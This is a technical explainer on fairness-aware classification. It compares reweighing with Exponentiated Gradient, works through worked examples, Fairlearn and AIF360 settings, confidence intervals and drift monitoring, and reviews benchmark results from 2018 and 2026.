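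In the weighted data, both groups have the same share of positive labels (60% for the ten applicants), so the weighted parity gap is 0.6 times the gap in true positive rates plus 0.4 times the gap in false positive rates. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds would therefore also satisfy parity on the weighted data, though not among real applicants.

The simulations by Ionescu and colleagues fit this account. Reweighing halved the gap in selection rates but reduced the gap in false negative rates (one minus the true positive rate) much more. That gap fell from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points when the second group's event rate was 7%, and from 10.3 to 2.1 when it was 13.5%.

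### Fixed and adjusted weights

Reweighing sets its penalty from the label counts before the model is trained, so the penalty is the same however large the model's disparity turns out to be. In one simulation by Ionescu and colleagues, a decision tree trained without weights had a gap of only 0.3 points in false negative rates. Reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

The fixed penalty can also be too weak. In the earlier example with the single feature X, the most accurate rule had a parity gap of 38 points with or without reweighing. Suppose the learner can also use sex. To remove the whole gap, Exponentiated Gradient raises the net multiplier to about 0.32, at which point the learner's objective is no worse if it rejects the men with X = 1 than if it accepts them. A mixture that rejects them 58% of the time equalizes selection rates but lowers accuracy from 83%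 to 71%, which a user may not accept.

Positive weights cannot close every gap. In the example with ten applicants, the learner could fit every label, so Exponentiated Gradient found a different classifier only after reversing some labels. Reweighing never reverses labels because it divides one positive frequency by another, so its weights are always positive.

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, prove a similar result for accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% for men and 20% for women, and the best model with equal rates has 25% for both. The first model has the lower weighted error under any non-negative group weights, so training never selects the second. Selecting it requires a negative weight, which rewards errors in one group and has the same effect as reversing that group's labels. Equal error rates make both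 groups worse off here, so needing negative weights can be a reason to reconsider the constraint.

When the features leave enough uncertainty about the labels, positive weights can be enough. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive the most accurate classifier for a chosen level of disparity and prove that ordinary training can recover it from data in which only the proportions of the group-and-label combinations have changed. The result assumes ideal training with unlimited data. It suggests that four weights, one for each combination, are often enough, and that reweighing leaves a gap because of the values it gives them. If many people lie exactly on the decision boundary, as can happen with yes/no features, the best classifier may also need to make some decisions at random.

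In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, reweighing gave solutions on the Pareto frontier, but often with substantial disparity. This is to be expected, because reweighing uses only one set of penalties. With Exponentiated Gradient, the user can move along the frontier by changing the slack.

### Adjusting the weights without changing labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a method that lies between Reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient. It measures the trained classifier's disparity and adjusts the weights, but it never changes a label. They keep the original labels partly because, they argue, a court could regard training on changed labels as training on falsified data.

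They assume that each person has a true probability of a positive label, and that these probabilities satisfy the chosen fairness measure. A labeller tries to be accurate but is biased against some groups. The recorded probabilities are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It follows that

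y_true(y | x) ∝ y_bias(y | x) · exp(Σ λ_k·c_k(x, y)),

where y_true and y_bias are the true and recorded probabilities of label y for someone with features x. The function c_k expresses fairness constraint k, and λ_k measures the strength of the bias.

For demographic parity, this means bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the factor for women is one third, a true probability of 90% becomes 75%, 50% becomes 25%, and 10% becomes 3.6%. Random mislabelling, as in Blum and Stangl's model, does not multiply everyone's odds by the same factor.

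The correcting weights for a group with coefficient λ are

e^λ / (1 + e^λ) for positive labels and 1 / (1 + e^λ) for negative labels.

In the example, e^λ is 3 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. They triple the recorded odds, which turns 75% back into 90%. Since the strength of the bias is unknown, the algorithm has to find λ by retraining:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights, which corresponds to λ = 0 for every group.
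2. Subtract the overall selection rate from each group's selection rate.
3. Multiply this difference by a learning rate and subtract the result from the group's λ.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain, and return to step 2.

For the ten applicants, the first classifier selects 80% of the men and 40% of the women, which differ from the overall rate of 60% by +0.2 and −0.2. With a learning rate of 1, the men's weights become 0.45 for positives and 0.55 for negatives, and the women's become 0.55 and 0.45. Doubling these weights gives those that Exponentiated Gradient would use for demographic parity with adjustments of +0.1 for men and −0.1 for women. Since the two weights in a group add up to 1, the adjustment stays between −1 and 1. Exponentiated Gradient reverses labels only outside that range.

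For equal opportunity, the algorithm compares selection rates only among people with positive labels. For equalized odds, it uses separate coefficients for positive and negative labels. Both versions use the recorded labels because the true labels are unknown.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with the correct weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people get more weight than others. With enough data and a flexible model, the classifier therefore approaches the true probabilities. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4 + 2D)), where n is the number of examples and D the number of features. With ten features, halving the bound takes 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as much data. If the data vary in only a few independent ways, the number of those ways replaces D. The theorem assumes the correct λ, and Jiang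 and Nachum do not prove that the updates find it.

The assumption about the true labels matters more in practice. If two groups actually repay loans at different rates, the demographic parity version treats that difference as label bias and removes it.

Jiang and Nachum's experiments used logistic regression and 100 rounds of updates. In 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and fairness measure, the method had lower disparity than ordinary training, post-processing and a method that adds fairness penalties to the loss. These are the test results for demographic parity, with disparity measured against the overall selection rate.

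| Dataset | Disparity before | Disparity after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, by age | 3.5 points | 0.6 points | 9.4% | 9.6% |
| COMPAS, by race and gender | 20.5 points | 1.6 points | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Communities and Crime, by race | 42.1 points | 1.1 points | 11.6% | 30.1% |
| German credit, by age | 7.7 points | 1.4 points | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Census Income, by gender and race | 11.7 points | 0.4 points | 14.2% | 16.5% |

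The task in Communities and Crime is to identify the 30% of communities with the most crime. The corrected model is hardly more useful than a classifier that labels every community low-crime, which would have an error of about 30% and no disparity.

They also tested whether the method recovers true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images of handwritten digits as "2", then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% with ordinary training on the altered labels, 96.2% with their method and 97.9% with training on the true labels. This is encouraging because the random relabelling does not follow their model of bias. But they knew the true share of 2s, and an employer usually does not know what share of each group is qualified.

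### What feedback adds and what it costs

Jiang and Nachum did not compare their method with reweighing, so their results don't show how much the feedback contributed. The genetic search by Saini and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, because it differs from reweighing only in the values of the weights. The searched weights did significantly better than both reweighing and equal weights on 10 of 11 datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the fairness goal concerned false negative rates. The search scored each of its 1,000 sets of weights by ten-fold cross-validation, so it trained about 10,000 forests, while reweighing needs only one.

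Other methods get feedback with less computation. In *OmniFair*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) combine accuracy and disparity in one weighted objective and adjust a single coefficient by retraining. They prove that disparity and accuracy each change in only one direction as the coefficient grows, so the search does not have to try every value. They report running times similar to those of preprocessing methods and up to 270 times shorter than those of in-processing methods. OmniFair also lets the weights depend on the current model's predictions, so it can enforce predictive parity, which Exponentiated Gradient cannot.

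Maheshwari and Perrot's FairGrad updates the weights after every gradient step, so it needs only one training run and returns a single model. This adds little computation because FairGrad estimates the disparity from predictions that training already produces. But it works only for models trained by gradient descent, and it has no guarantees like those for Exponentiated Gradient. Its estimates also become unreliable when groups are small. In Maheshwari and Perrot's experiments, which included Exponentiated Gradient, no method was consistently best in both accuracy and fairness.

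Weights tuned with feedback from a model also depend on the type of model. *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (2023), which proposes a competing method, tuned OmniFair's weights with one type of model and then used them to train another. The weights did not improve the fairness of XGBoost models. A user who switches from logistic regression to boosted trees should therefore repeat the tuning. Reweighing's weights stay the same, though their effect on the new model may differ.

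Recent methods also change what the weights depend on. To reduce differences in influence between groups, *IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one example's weight would affect the trained model. In tests on seven datasets, it balanced fairness and predictive performance better than earlier preprocessing methods. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) applies fairness constraints to the weights used in boosting, but gives no formal guarantee for the final classifier.

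Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, object to weights that depend on the label because they can lead to a model that could be improved for one group without harming another. In the example of the ten applicants, if sex is an input, reweighing moves the acceptance threshold to 73% for men and 31% for women. Each group has the fewest errors at 50%, so both end up with more errors than under ordinary training. Tanji and colleagues therefore learn one weight per group, chosen to minimise a given fairness measure.

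This prevents the waste but limits what the weights can do. A flexible model that uses sex as an input can fit men and women separately. Group weights then change nothing, and the parity gap remains. The method is more useful for simpler models that have to compromise between groups. The objection also assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If they are biased, a model that disagrees with them more often may be making better decisions. Tanji and colleagues compared their method only with others that weight by group, so their experiments do not show whether it does better than reweighing or Exponentiated Gradient. One version ran out of memory at 25,000 examples on a laptop with 32 GB, and they developed another for larger datasets.

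## Running both methods and checking the result

Both methods are available in open-source Python libraries. AIF360 contains reweighing and a wrapper around Fairlearn's implementation of Exponentiated Gradient. The package index piwheels lists Fairlearn 0.14.0 (June 2026) and AIF360 0.6.1 (April 2024) as the latest releases. Fairlearn's online documentation already covers the development version 0.15.0 and gives the same default settings for Exponentiated Gradient as the documentation for release 0.12.

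### The procedure in order

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, each with similar proportions of every combination of group and label. If the classifier will decide future cases, use the most recent cases as the test set instead.
2. Train the base learner without any correction. Record its accuracy and each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate on the validation set. This is the baseline.
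3. For reweighing, count groups and labels in the training set only, calculate the weights and pass them to the learner. For Exponentiated Gradient, pass the training set, the protected attribute and the constraint.
4. Tune the learner's settings and the slack on the validation set, repeating step 3 each time. Tune the baseline just as carefully, or the comparison will favour the corrected model.
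5. Run the baseline and the chosen classifier once on the test set, and report every rate with a confidence interval for each group.

The weights should be used only in training. If they are also used in measurement, a classifier that reproduces the ten job applicants' labels will appear to have no parity gap, when the real gap is 40 points. If the data is resampled instead of weighted, it has to be split into training and test sets first, because otherwise copies of the same person can end up in both.

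Cross-validation trains and tests on several splits in turn, and the user has to recalculate the weights for each split. A preprocessing step in a scikit-learn pipeline must return only the transformed data, but AIF360's `Reweighing` also returns weights, so it does not fit into an ordinary pipeline. AIF360 offers `ReweighingMeta` as a workaround. The `ReweighingClassifier` in skfair, a small third-party library, calculates the weights and trains the classifier in one step, so cross-validation recalculates the weights automatically.

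If the data already have weights, such as survey weights, AIF360's reweighing multiplies them by its own. If the user does not name a protected attribute, it uses every protected attribute in the dataset and gives each combination its own weights. For Census Income, it reweighs by sex and race together.

### Learners that accept weights

Fairlearn requires a base learner whose training function accepts a weight for each example. In scikit-learn, logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting accept these weights, as do XGBoost and LightGBM. Nearest-neighbour classifiers do not, so they need resampled data. If the learner is the last step of a pipeline, the user has to set `sample_weight_name` so that the weights reach it. For a step called "classifier", the value is `classifier__sample_weight`. For classification, the labels must be 0 and 1.

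Weights may have little effect even when the learning algorithm accepts them. A decision tree predicts the label with the larger total weight in each leaf, the group of cases at the end of a branch. Suppose a leaf contains four women who were hired and six who were rejected. Reweighing's weights of 1.5 and 0.67 turn these counts into 6 and 4, so the prediction changes from rejection to hiring. But if a tree grows until every leaf contains only one label, each leaf predicts that label whatever the weights are, and the weights can affect only the choice of splits. Limiting the depth or requiring a minimum number of people per leaf keeps some leaves mixed.

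### Choosing the constraint and the slack

Fairlearn has one class for each constraint. `DemographicParity` and `EqualizedOdds` are named after their measures, and `TruePositiveRateParity` enforces equal opportunity. There are also classes for equal false positive rates and equal error rates. All of them accept control features, which restrict the comparison to people with the same value of some other feature. A university could require equal admission rates for men and women within each department rather than across the whole university. Fairlearn advises caution with control features, because one such as income may reflect past discrimination.

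The method minimises the error rate by default, but the user can also set separate costs for false positives and false negatives in Fairlearn's `ErrorRate` objective. A lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan could set these to 5 and 1.

The slack is the constraint's `difference_bound`, which Fairlearn sets to 0.01 unless the user chooses a value or a ratio. It limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so with two groups the user multiplies the permitted gap between them by the larger group's share. Men make up 67% of Census Income, so under demographic parity a permitted gap of 5 points needs a bound of 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.033. For equalized odds, the user does this calculation separately for people with positive and negative labels and takes the smaller result. With more than two groups, a bound of half the permitted gap is always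 strict enough.

A ratio needs a similar conversion. With `ratio_bound=0.8`, every group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the overall rate. Two groups of equal size could then have rates of 0.8 and 1.2 times the overall rate, a ratio of 0.67. To keep that ratio at 0.8 or more, the user would have to set the bound to about 0.89.

### The other settings

Fairlearn documents these defaults for the algorithm itself, and AIF360's wrapper uses the same values.

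| Setting | Default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| `eps` | 0.01 | The cap B on the total of the multipliers, which is 1/eps |
| `max_iter` | 50 | The maximum number of rounds |
| `nu` | automatic | The stopping gap at which the algorithm ends early |
| `eta0` | 2.0 | The initial learning rate, which is eta0/B |
| `run_linprog_step` | on | Whether a linear program chooses the probabilities in the mixture |

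Despite its name, `eps` is no longer the slack ε. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of fairlearn*, `eps` set both the slack and the cap until version 0.5.0 moved the slack to the constraint. Raising `eps` from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore leaves the slack at 0.01 but lowers B from 100 to 20. The multipliers rarely need to be that high, so the result may hardly change. This is the likely reason if a user tries many values of `eps` and gets nearly the same model each time. To explore the trade-off between accuracy and disparity, the user should vary `difference_bound` instead. In AIF360 this means passing a Fairlearn constraint object, such as `DemographicParity(difference_bound=0.05)`, because the name "DemographicParity" alone leaves the slack at 0.01.

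**Convergence threshold.** If the user does not set `nu`, Fairlearn calculates it by multiplying the standard error of the first classifier's training error by a constant. For an error rate of 15%, the standard error is about 0.011 with 1,000 examples and 0.002 with 30,000. A more exact solution would be of little use because the error can't be estimated that precisely from the data. In an earlier version of the code, the threshold is zero for a learner that makes no training errors, so the algorithm always runs for the maximum number of rounds.

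**Learning rate.** A low rate wastes rounds, and a high one makes the multipliers overshoot. The ten-applicant example needed five rounds to produce a second classifier at the default rate, but would need only two with `eta0=8`. The code can lower the rate by itself, so it makes sense to change `eta0` only when more rounds have not helped. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* warns that convergence can be slow and sensitive to the learning rate and the tolerance.

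**Linear program.** This step chooses the mixture's probabilities to minimise

error + B × (largest amount by which the mixture exceeds a limit).

With B = 100, exceeding a limit by one percentage point is penalized as much as getting every prediction wrong, so the program stays within the limits whenever the available classifiers allow it. There is little reason to turn the program off, since a plain average converges more slowly.

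### What the documented guarantee means

After a run, the attribute `best_gap_` contains the smallest stopping gap the algorithm found. Fairlearn guarantees that the classifier's error is within 2·best_gap of the lowest possible under the constraint, and that it violates the constraint by at most 2·(eps + best_gap).

Suppose the slack and `eps` are both 0.01, and `best_gap_` is 0.004. The error is at most 0.8 percentage points above the best possible, and no group's rate is more than 2 × (0.01 + 0.004) = 0.028, or 2.8 points, from the overall rate. With two equal-sized groups, the gap between them can reach 5.6 points, even though the user set the slack to one point.

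The formula dates from when `eps` was also the slack, and it fails if the two differ. With a slack of 0.05 and the other values unchanged, it still gives 2.8 points, which is less than the 5 points that the constraint itself permits. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues gives a limit that works in both cases:

difference_bound + eps × (1 + 2·best_gap).

This is 2.0 points in the first case and 6.0 in the second. Both versions apply only to the training data and assume that the base learner finds the best classifier in every round.

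### Reading a finished run

An AIF360 example notebook trains logistic regression on 70% of the Census Income dataset and tests it on the rest. It uses equalized odds by sex and race as the constraint, with the default settings. The odds gap here is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| | Accuracy | Odds gap by sex | Odds gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 84.6% | 9.3 points | 6.8 points |
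| Exponentiated Gradient | 83.4% | 2.4 points | 2.5 points |

The run trained logistic regression 29 times. `max_iter` limits the number of rounds, but a round can include several training runs because calculating the stopping gap also requires training. The notebook uses a single split and gives no confidence intervals. It also computes accuracy and the two gaps from separate random draws of the predictions, so they do not describe exactly the same decisions.

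Some problems are visible in the attributes of the fitted model.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| `last_iter_` is 49, the last of 50 rounds, and `best_gap_` is above `nu` | The algorithm ran out of rounds | Raise `max_iter`, then adjust `eta0` |
| `best_gap_` is small, but the training rates exceed the limit in the theorem | The base learner misses better classifiers | Use another learner, or one with different settings |
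| `weights_` gives one classifier a probability of 1, and it makes the same decisions as the baseline | The baseline already meets the constraint on the training data | Check the gap on the validation set |
| `n_oracle_calls_dummy_returned_` is above 0 | Relabelling gave every example the same label, so the code used a constant classifier | Check that classifier's probability in the mixture, and lower `eta0` |

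The second diagnosis works because approving everyone satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds. A learner that can produce such a classifier can always meet these constraints, so a large violation means that it failed to find a classifier that does.

### Random decisions

Exponentiated Gradient usually returns a mixture of classifiers, so some people's outcomes depend on chance. To count them, the user can add up the probabilities of the classifiers that accept each person. Anyone with a total strictly between 0 and 1 could get either decision. In the lender's mixture of two classifiers, this applies to the ten women whom only the second classifier approves, or 5% of applicants. In the mixture for the ten job applicants, it applies to seven.

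These totals also give a more precise measure of disparity. Their average over a group is the group's exact expected selection rate on the test set, whereas a single random draw adds noise. For the lender's 100 women, that noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

Fairlearn's `predict` function accepts an integer as `random_state` to make its output reproducible, which is useful in testing but can cause a serious error in deployment. If a lender scores applicants one at a time and passes the same integer each time, every applicant gets the same random number. The second classifier has a probability of 0.4, so the ten women are either all approved or all refused, depending on the integer. The parity gap is then always 14 points or always 24, instead of the 20 points the lender intended. The lender can avoid this by deriving the integer from a permanent identifier for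 each person, so that different people get different draws but the same person gets the same answer every time.

If an institution cannot accept random decisions, it can use a single classifier from the mixture or from grid search. For the lender, using the second classifier alone would lower accuracy by 0.6 points compared with the mixture.

### Loss of usable scores

Many institutions need a risk estimate as well as a decision, for example to set an interest rate. A mixture does not provide one. Its code calculates the probability that the mixture will accept a person, which is different from the probability that the person will repay. In the lender's mixture, the acceptance probability can only be 0, 0.4 or 1. AIF360's wrapper has a `predict_proba` function that returns "probability estimates", which a user could easily mistake for estimates of risk.

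The user can detect the problem by sorting the validation set by score and comparing the scores with the observed outcomes. If 90% of the people with a score of 1 repaid, the score is not a probability of repayment. Grid search returns one model, and Fairlearn can output its probabilities if the base learner produces them, but fairness weights distort these too.

Reweighing also distorts the predicted probabilities. If the model in the ten-applicant example uses sex as an input, the shift in the odds turns a true probability of 60% into a predicted 36% for a man and 77% for a woman. Recalibrating the scores separately for each sex would restore the probabilities but undo the correction. An institution can instead train a second, unweighted model to estimate risk and use the corrected one only for decisions, but any disparity in interest rates based on those risk estimates would remain.

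### Models that fit the training data too closely

When a large neural network can avoid all training errors, the usual logistic loss makes the weights matter less and less as training continues.

Let m be an example's margin, which measures how far its score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. For large m, the logistic loss is approximately e^(−m), so an example with weight W contributes

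W·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln W)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln W. A weight of 7.5 reduces it by about 2, which is a large change for margins around 3 but a small one for margins around 100. If the network can separate the two classes perfectly, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins, so the effect of the weights fades.

Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* Weights affected their networks early in training, but the effect diminished with further passes through the data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation both restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. They considered regularisation an unsatisfactory remedy because users have no way to know how much of it corresponds to the intended weights.

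Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replied in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the cause is the loss function and not the size of the network. If the loss falls like 1/m^α instead of exponentially, a weighted example contributes

W/m^α = 1/(m/W^(1/α))^α.

The weight now divides the margin by a fixed factor, so it matters as much for large margins as for small ones. For example, with α = 3, a weight of 8 always halves the margin. Experiments with neural networks supported this remedy.

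Adjusting the weights during training does not necessarily help. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a broad class of such methods, very large models end up close to where unweighted training would take them. Mild regularisation that leaves training accuracy almost unchanged did not prevent this. Their analysis covers weights that change while a single model is training, whereas Exponentiated Gradient trains a new model in each round and can also reverse labels, and a flexible network would learn the reversed labels.

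The user can recognise this problem when training with and without fairness weights produces nearly the same decisions on the validation set. The user can then stop training earlier, regularise more strongly or choose a smaller model. They can also discard examples from over-represented combinations of group and label, which changes the examples the model has to fit.

### Constraints met in training but missed on test data

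A model that makes no errors on its training data satisfies equalized odds there, so Exponentiated Gradient returns it unchanged. Its error rates on new people may still differ between groups, as they did for the network that Deng and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs.

The user can detect this failure by comparing the gap on the training and validation sets. If the gap is much larger on the validation set and accuracy is much lower, the model is overfitting and needs to be simpler. If the gap is much larger but accuracy is similar, the user can reduce `difference_bound` until the validation gap is acceptable. This works only if the validation set is large enough to measure the gap reliably. Otherwise the user will select a value that happened to do well on those particular people, and the gap will be larger again on the test set.

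Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019) developed a more systematic solution in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. Their algorithm trains the classifier on one dataset and adjusts the multipliers according to the violations on another. A model that has memorised the first dataset still gets a penalty for disparities on the second. Fairlearn's implementation uses the same data for both, so applying this idea would require changing its code.

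### Confidence intervals and small groups

The lender's test set has 100 men and 100 women, with a parity gap of 24 points. The standard error of this gap is

√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.36 × 0.64/100) = 0.069,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 37 points. The gap in true positive rates is even less certain, because only the 60 men and 40 women who repaid count towards it. It is 20 points, with an interval of about 2 to 38. When selection rates are near 50%, measuring a parity gap to within 2 points takes about 4,800 people per group. A test on a few hundred people cannot show whether a classifier meets a slack of 0.01.

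Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* recommends the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample from the test set, with replacement and of the same size, and recalculates each measure. The spread of the results gives the interval. The guide suggests that about 100 samples can give reasonable estimates, but a 95% interval needs more, because only two or three samples out of 100 lie beyond each end. It also warns that overlapping intervals for two groups do not show that the groups' rates are equal. It is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself and check whether all of it lies within the permitted range.

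Fairlearn's difference measure is unsuitable for this because it is never negative. Two groups of 100 people with the same true selection rate of 48% would show an average difference of 5.6 percentage points on this measure by chance. Subtracting the rates in a fixed order, such as men minus women, avoids this bias. To measure how much a method changed the gap, the user should calculate both models' gaps on each bootstrap sample and subtract one from the other.

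The bootstrap can fail for very small groups. If a classifier selects none of the ten members of a minority group in the test set, every bootstrap sample also gives a selection rate of 0%, so the interval has no width. Fairlearn's *Plotting Metrics with Errors* uses Wilson intervals for accuracy and recall (the true positive rate), and the same formula works for selection rates. For zero selected out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%.

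Cross-validation makes better use of a small group because every member is tested once. If the data include 50 members of a minority, a test set with 30% of the data contains 15 of them, and a selection rate near 50% is uncertain by about 25 points in either direction. Testing all 50 reduces the uncertainty to about 14 points. Repeating the procedure with different splits also shows how much the trained model varies, which an interval from one test set does not capture. If the minority's selection rate changes greatly between splits, the user needs more data, broader groups or smoothed counts before relying on the weights.

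### Changes in the population after deployment

Both methods correct a classifier for the population in the training data. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 60% of women. Among women, 40% would repay, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 40%. If the share of women who would repay falls to 30% while the classifier and both rates stay the same, the lender will approve 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% of women, creating a parity gap of 5 points.

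A lender can monitor selection rates as soon as it makes decisions, but it can monitor true and false positive rates only after loans fall due, and only for approved applicants. Monitoring also requires the protected attribute, even if the classifier does not use it. With 500 men and 500 women applying each month, the monthly gap in selection rates is uncertain by about 6 percentage points in either direction, so a 5-point change would be hard to distinguish from chance. Pooling six months of data reduces the uncertainty to about 2.5 points.

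If the gap persists, the lender should first check whether the mix of applicants or the share who repay has changed in either group. With reweighing, it can then recount the groups and labels in recent data and retrain. With Exponentiated Gradient, it has to run the whole algorithm again, because the old multipliers and mixture probabilities were computed for the old population. In either case, the lender needs a fresh test set for the new classifier, because it has already used the old set to judge the previous classifier.

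## What comparisons on real data found across classifiers

In the latest benchmark to test both methods, *Where to Intervene?* (July 2026), Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight ways of reducing disparity with three base learners (XGBoost, logistic regression and random forests), repeating every run with 20 random seeds. They trained some models on real records and others on artificial records that protect privacy. Nearly all their written conclusions are about the artificial records, so the conclusions do not carry over directly to a lender or employer that trains on its own data.

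### The 2026 benchmark

A bank that cannot share its records can publish artificial ones with similar statistics. AIM, the program that Angelozzi and Arcolezi mainly used for this, counts how often combinations of a few features occur in the real records, adds random noise to the counts and generates artificial records that match the noisy counts. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record can change the probability of any result by more than a fixed factor. The benchmark covers twelve levels of protection, from a factor of 1.05 at the strictest to one so large that the guarantee means little.

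| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | 47,621 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 5,050 | Reoffending | Race |
| ACSIncome, Utah | 16,337 | Income above the median of $38,000 | Sex |
| Bias on Demand | 30,000 | Simulated outcome | Simulated group |

For each dataset, they trained models on the original records and on the private synthetic ones, with and without a fairness method. They tested every model on original records they had set aside.

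With synthetic training data, reweighing narrowed the parity gap on all four datasets but had less effect on the gap in true positive rates. It also lowered accuracy, though the paper is somewhat inconsistent about this loss, calling it limited in the detailed analysis and measurable in the discussion. Exponentiated Gradient narrowed both gaps moderately. Its accuracy stayed close to that of an uncorrected model also trained on synthetic data, so it added little to the loss that the privacy noise had already caused.

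The methods differ most clearly with XGBoost, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi used for their main results. They write that the pattern held for all three base learners, but they describe both methods in the same terms for the other two. With random forests, both methods reduced disparity meaningfully with a moderate loss of performance. With logistic regression, both reduced it while staying close to the uncorrected model.

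Census Income was a partial exception for logistic regression, because several fairness methods lowered its accuracy on that dataset. The uncorrected model identified too few of the people with high incomes, and the fairness methods made it identify more. In an invented example, 25 of 100 people have high incomes, and an uncorrected model finds 10 of them and wrongly adds 2 others, for an accuracy of 83%. A corrected model that finds 15 and wrongly adds 9 has an accuracy of 81%, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises from 0.54 to 0.61. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi used F1 instead of accuracy, most of the apparent loss disappeared.

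Bias on Demand lets researchers control the kind of bias in the data. Across six versions of this data, reweighing and Exponentiated Gradient offered comparable trade-offs overall, and the better method depended on the bias and the base learner. The XGBoost models in this test used data from the MST synthesizer, while the other two base learners used data from AIM, so a difference between XGBoost and the others may come from the synthesizer. In a separate test with MST and XGBoost, reweighing narrowed the parity gap on Census Income but widened the gap in true positive rates.

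Angelozzi and Arcolezi plot their results on real data without printing the numbers, but their text compares them with the results on synthetic data. Reweighing was less accurate on synthetic data than on real data, and Exponentiated Gradient generally reduced disparity less on synthetic data than fairness methods did on real data. The conclusion that Exponentiated Gradient achieves only limited reductions therefore applies to synthetic data.

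This may be because the two methods use different information from the data. Reweighing uses only the number of people with each combination of group and label, which is the kind of count that AIM tries to preserve. Exponentiated Gradient also measures how a classifier's predictions differ between groups, and predictions depend on many features at once. Suppose a classifier approves 30% of men and 25% of women in the synthetic data, but 32% of men and 17% of women among real applicants. Exponentiated Gradient would correct for a gap of 5 points when the real gap is 15. Angelozzi and Arcolezi did not test this explanation.

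The published figures pool the results for the fairness methods. On synthetic data, applying one of these methods narrowed the parity gap by 8.8 points on average and the gap in true positive rates by 11.9 points. Each gap narrowed in about three quarters of the comparisons, but the difference in accuracy between groups grew by 2 points. The confidence intervals are very narrow because they are based on about 21,000 pairs of runs. Those runs come from only four datasets, so the intervals understate how much the results would vary on other datasets.

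A second pooled analysis scores each model by its distance from an ideal model:

score = √(½·(1 − accuracy)² + ½·gap²).

Angelozzi and Arcolezi took the best pre-processing method and the best in-processing method in each setting and compared both with post-processing, using scores where lower is better. Half of the scores use F1 in place of accuracy. The differences from post-processing imply that pre-processing scored about 0.0095 lower than in-processing. For a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 10 points, that is equivalent to narrowing the gap by 3.5 points. However, they chose the best pre-processing result from three methods and the best in-processing result from two, so pre-processing would usually score better even if all five methods were equally good.

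### The opposite picture in 2018

Agarwal and colleagues had compared the methods on real data eight years earlier. Reweighing often left substantial disparity, while Exponentiated Gradient could reach much lower levels. They trained logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on 75% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The datasets were Census Income, COMPAS, the Dutch census and records of 20,649 law students, which were used to predict who would pass the bar exam.

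Exponentiated Gradient matched or beat every other method within statistical uncertainty. Almost all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. Relative to its starting level, error rose most on the Dutch census data. This fits the theorems of Kamiran and Calders, since the Dutch data have a much larger disparity to remove than the Census Income data.

The method's inventors ran these tests, and they included reweighing only for demographic parity. But several differences in design could explain the disagreement with the 2026 benchmark even if both sets of results are correct.

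Agarwal and colleagues ran Exponentiated Gradient with slacks from 0.001 to 0.1 and drew a curve through the results, whereas reweighing gave them one point. Angelozzi and Arcolezi kept the slack fixed, which gave them one point for each method. If both points lie on the same curve and reweighing's is further towards low disparity, reweighing will appear to remove more disparity and lose more accuracy, which is the pattern in the 2026 benchmark. A smaller slack might have moved Exponentiated Gradient to the same point.

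Angelozzi and Arcolezi tried 25 combinations of the maximum number of rounds and the stopping gap `nu` to see whether better settings would help, but the results changed only slightly. Neither setting lowers the disparity that the algorithm permits.

The 2018 experiments measured the same disparity that the algorithm had to limit. The 2026 paper reports gaps in parity, true positive rates and accuracy, but does not name the constraint that Exponentiated Gradient enforced. If it was equalized odds, a remaining parity gap would not mean that the algorithm had failed. Disparities also look smaller in the 2018 charts because Agarwal and colleagues use a measure on which a parity gap of 10 points on Census Income counts as 6.7. This doesn't affect rankings within either study.

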